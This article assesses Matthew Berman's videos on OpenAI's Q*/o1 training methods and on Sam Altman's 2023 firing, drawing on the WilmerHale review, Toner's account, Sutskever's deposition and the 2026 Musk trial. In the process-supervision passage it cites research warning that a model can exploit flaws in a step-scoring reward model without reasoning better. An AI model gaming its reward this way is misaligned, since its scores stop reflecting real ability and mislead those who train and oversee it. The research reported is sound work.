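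Liu's suggestion of STaR was the best specific guess in Berman's video. A source likened Strawberry to STaR, and both methods have a model learn from its own reasoning, which is also why synthetic data fits. As its inventors pointed out, STaR is a rough form of reinforcement learning, with a reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The likeness doesn't make the two methods the same, though, and OpenAI has kept the details of o1's training secret. Berman's own guess that Q* was a combination was also right, but so vague that it would have been hard to get wrong.

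AlphaGo was a useful comparison up to a point. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya said OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think, and Brown said AlphaGo had also been much stronger when it had time to think before a move. But AlphaGo used a form of tree search that suited Go and didn't work in poker, for example, while o1's way of thinking was much more general.

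This counts against Lambert's favourite theory, a search through a tree of possible steps. The researchers had wondered how to make a model detect its mistakes and try another approach. Brown said the model began to do both almost by itself once it could think for longer. Lightman remembered reading the model's reasoning and seeing it stop, conclude it had gone wrong and go back. OpenAI may have used tree search in training, but nothing in the interview suggests that o1 depended on it.

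Process supervision is harder to score. Lightman worked on both the 2023 paper and o1, which clearly links the two, and TechCrunch wrote that test-time computation let the models verify their steps. But it is unknown whether OpenAI rewarded o1 for individual steps during training, and there are good reasons why it might not have. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that human marks for each step are expensive, and trains a model to check steps by rewarding it only for judging the final result correctly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model that scores its steps, without reasoning any better.

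The video's boldest technical suggestion was that Q* might be a new architecture, as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models). The reasoning was that predicting the next word could never amount to understanding a proof. It's unclear whether the suggestion was Berman's own, but it was wrong about what OpenAI had done. Lightman had shared some of the doubt about next-word prediction. He hadn't expected a model that only predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time to backtrack, and he changed his mind when he saw it happen.

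Nothing public confirms that Q-learning or A* had any part in the project, and the researchers didn't explain the name Q*. Lightman said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI chose the later name, Strawberry, because it needed a code name and somebody in the room was eating a box of strawberries.

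## Later evidence on the firing, and Berman's return to it in 2025

The board gave no examples when it accused Altman. Examples came out between March 2024 and May 2026, many of them under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most concerned whether the directors and Altman's own executives could believe what he told them. The evidence also showed that the directors had acted hastily and checked very little. Berman returned to the subject in November 2025, after Sutskever's sworn account became public.

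### The WilmerHale review

Altman had accepted an investigation as a condition of his return, and in December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. According to OpenAI, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the findings in March 2024 but published only a summary.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him, and that their statement of 17 November gave their reasons accurately. It ruled out, as reasons for the firing, concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and what the company had told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning the people who most needed to know, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer. It found that they had expected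 the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee the upheaval. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The most helpful finding for Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This only weakly clears him, because a board can have good reason to fire a chief executive without being forced to, and WilmerHale also found that the decision was within the board's discretion. The summary doesn't state whether Altman had lied to anyone.

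The review warrants caution. Taylor and Larry Summers, whose committee oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. One person the lawyers interviewed told *The Washington Post* that the firm offered no confidential way to share information, which may have discouraged people who still worked for Altman. The board announced the findings and Altman's return as a director at the same time. He apologised for his treatment of one former director, saying, "I could have handled that situation with more grace and care."

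### Toner's examples

Helen Toner gave the first detailed account by a director in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. A forum post, *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member*, reproduces the main passage. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She gave four examples:

- The directors were not told in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and learned of it on Twitter.
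- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund that carried the company's name, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

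The ChatGPT example is the most memorable and probably the weakest. A commenter on the forum pointed out that people at OpenAI thought of the launch as a "low-key research preview". Developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022, and few people expected ChatGPT to become a sensation. The other three are more serious because they involve false or missing information on matters a board is supposed to supervise.

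Toner said Altman always had an innocent explanation for any single incident. The directors' case therefore rested on the number of incidents, which made it hard to explain in a short public statement. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, which is further evidence against Q* as the cause.

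### The Sutskever memo

The journalist Keach Hagey published an inside account of the firing in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 March 2025. She wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for the board to change enough to replace Altman, and that he had expected employees to cheer. Lawyers in Musk v. Altman questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces the released pages. He confirmed the first statement but corrected the second, saying he had not expected employees to cheer or to feel strongly either way.

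Sutskever said he had spent at least a year considering Altman's removal. It hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and they asked him, most likely through Adam D'Angelo, to collect supporting screenshots.

The resulting 52-page memo accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in an email that disappeared after reading, because he feared a leak and believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

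Mira Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and many of the claims. One claim was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati's word when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why he hadn't spoken to the people the memo named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

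Under questioning he said that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand information should lead to further investigation. He didn't know whether the directors had talked to the people the memo suggested, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. None of this was a retraction, and when asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one of the disputed episodes, he said no.

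Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI in his testimony, though they may not have affected it.

### Berman's video on the deposition

Berman's video of 4 November 2025 appears under two titles, one of them "Ex-OpenAI Founder FINALLY Reveals What happened...". He went through the deposition and added background on the people in it. The description linked to a sponsor, his newsletter and his guides, but it didn't link to his sources, as the description of his 2023 video did.

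According to Video Highlight's *Ex-OpenAI Founder FINALLY Reveals What happened*, Berman covered the memo's origins, Murati's screenshots and the decision not to tell Altman. He said that the allegations of lying and undermining executives were already known around the time of the firing. The general complaint was known then, but the memo and its examples were not.

Berman was careful with the memo's weakest claims. He told viewers that Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, had denied that the company fired Altman. Graham said Altman agreed to step down once he was going to work full time on OpenAI. Berman also pointed out that Sutskever had relied on Murati alone for the story about Brockman and Stripe. He reported Sutskever's view that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

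Berman gave Toner more space than he had in 2023. He included her podcast complaints about ChatGPT, Altman's financial interests and the safety processes, so his viewers heard a director's own reasons for the firing. They also heard Sutskever's view that her paper was a strange thing for a director to publish and close to "obviously inappropriate". At one point Sutskever had supported removing her from the board. The transcript places this in the discussion of October 2023, a few weeks before he and Toner voted together to remove Altman, but the summary treats it as a change of heart after the firing.

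Berman presented the proposed merger with Anthropic as little-known news, but the press had reported the approach during the crisis. Sutskever's testimony added many details. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the weekend after the firing, probably on Saturday 18 November, and that they then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He didn't know which side had made the first approach.

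Nothing in the released testimony puts the merger proposal before Altman's firing. Eddy's questions suggested that the directors fired him to hand OpenAI to a competitor, since she also asked about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic. But the board had an obvious reason to consider a merger after the firing, because it had just lost its chief executive and was about to lose its staff. The talks ended very quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

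Berman also observed that the affair left Altman more powerful than before. The summary attributes some of this to Sutskever, but in the released pages he speaks about power only in general terms, saying that the person in charge of AGI will probably be good at gaining it and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. The observation about Altman therefore looks like Berman's own, and it was a good one. At the trial six months later, Altman said he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return and wanted a new one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman, who ran both the foundation and the business it oversees, could fire himself. Altman replied that he had "no present intent of doing so".

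Nothing in the summary indicates that Berman mentioned his 2023 video, or that he withdrew or repeated his criticism of the directors. He presented their case more fully than before, but that doesn't show he had changed his mind.

### The trial

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, *The New Yorker* described memos about Altman by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei is a competitor, but his notes show that not all the complaints began with Sutskever and Murati.

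In May the jury watched recorded testimony from Toner, Tasha McCauley and Murati. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a longer version, in which she also cited his manipulation of board processes and the concerns of two members of his management team. She said she first heard about ChatGPT's release after an employee asked another director whether the board knew, which differs slightly from the account that she learned about it on Twitter.

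McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors seriously doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. They were also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

Murati testified that Altman had told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and had been "creating chaos". But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he had reversed his position and signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company.

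Altman testified on 12 May that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied having misled anyone at the company. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the present directors, according to AP. Taylor joined the board after the firing, so this is weak evidence about what Altman told the previous board.

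OpenAI won on 18 May, but the verdict did not settle who was telling the truth. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. They had deliberated for about two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Musk announced an appeal, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would not have had to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman, because the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit.

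### How far safety was a reason

WilmerHale found that product safety did not drive the decision, while Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. These accounts can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A director may object to false information about who checked a model without having a view on whether that model is dangerous.

The best-documented example involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. An internal committee at OpenAI, the deployment safety board, reviewed new models. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had said a new model could skip this review. Sutskever's memo had a section on the same episode, but in his deposition he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

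McCauley also testified about the false statement, but said it concerned a launch in India, according to an account on Sarkari Forms. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian launch as one of GPT-4, the earlier model, and calls it one of the red flags that led to the firing. The reports may have merged two incidents. The evidence for the statement about the lawyers may also be weaker than the number of witnesses suggests, since Sutskever's version came from Murati and McCauley's could have too. But Murati gave her first-hand account under oath.

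David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that, assuming Molo could prove the facts, a board could not accept a false claim that no safety review was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley said that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher while the directors doubted that they had meaningful oversight of the business. Safety was therefore part of why honesty mattered so much to the directors, but there is little evidence that they fired Altman because they thought a particular product was too dangerous to release.

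### Berman's claims of 18 November

Berman was right that the board had shown no evidence for its charge, but the directors had evidence by the time he recorded the video, including the 52-page memo. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati have since all testified that Altman lied to or misled people. The first three voted to fire him, so they have a reason to defend that decision. Murati's testimony is the most persuasive because she wanted him to keep his job. Altman denies the charge and no court has ruled on it, but the directors clearly had substantial reasons to distrust him.

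His suggestion that the cause was a dispute over pace and profit has held up less well. WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development, and the complaints in the memo were about how Altman treated people and what he told them. Commercial pressure was still part of the background. In an article in *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were writing about AI companies in general, and the article doesn't show that they fired Altman for moving too fast.

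Berman placed Murati on Sutskever's side, though he thought she had taken no part in the decision. She was much more involved in the case against Altman than he could have known. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that she had been an important source of the directors' concerns, which she strongly denied at the time. Sutskever later testified that she had probably seen the finished memo. She fits neither of Berman's two camps, because she provided much of the evidence for a decision she opposed.

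Berman also told viewers that Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI, as Altman had been saying in public, but this was too broad. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, though no direct stake. Molo challenged Altman for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity without mentioning this interest. Its size is unclear, and it may have been too small to influence him. Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund is a separate matter, because legal ownership of a fund doesn't necessarily entitle the owner to its profits. The directors could reasonably have expected Altman to tell them about both.

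Berman's harshest judgement was that the board had made a terrible decision. Later evidence strongly supports him on the process, which WilmerHale and Sutskever both described as rushed. Sutskever also said that Toner and McCauley came to the office only from time to time and had "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, which fits Berman's picture of part-time directors who were too detached from the company. The firing also worked against the directors' own aim, because it strengthened Altman.

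The board's reasons for firing Altman were much better than its process. Directors can't supervise a company if they can't believe its chief executive, and supervision was this board's main purpose. Secrecy before the vote was also defensible, given how quickly Altman rallied the staff and investors afterwards, though it meant the directors could not check the memo with more people without risking a leak. But once Altman was out, fear that he would stop them was no longer a reason to stay silent. They may have wanted to protect their sources, but even Murati was asking them for a better explanation.
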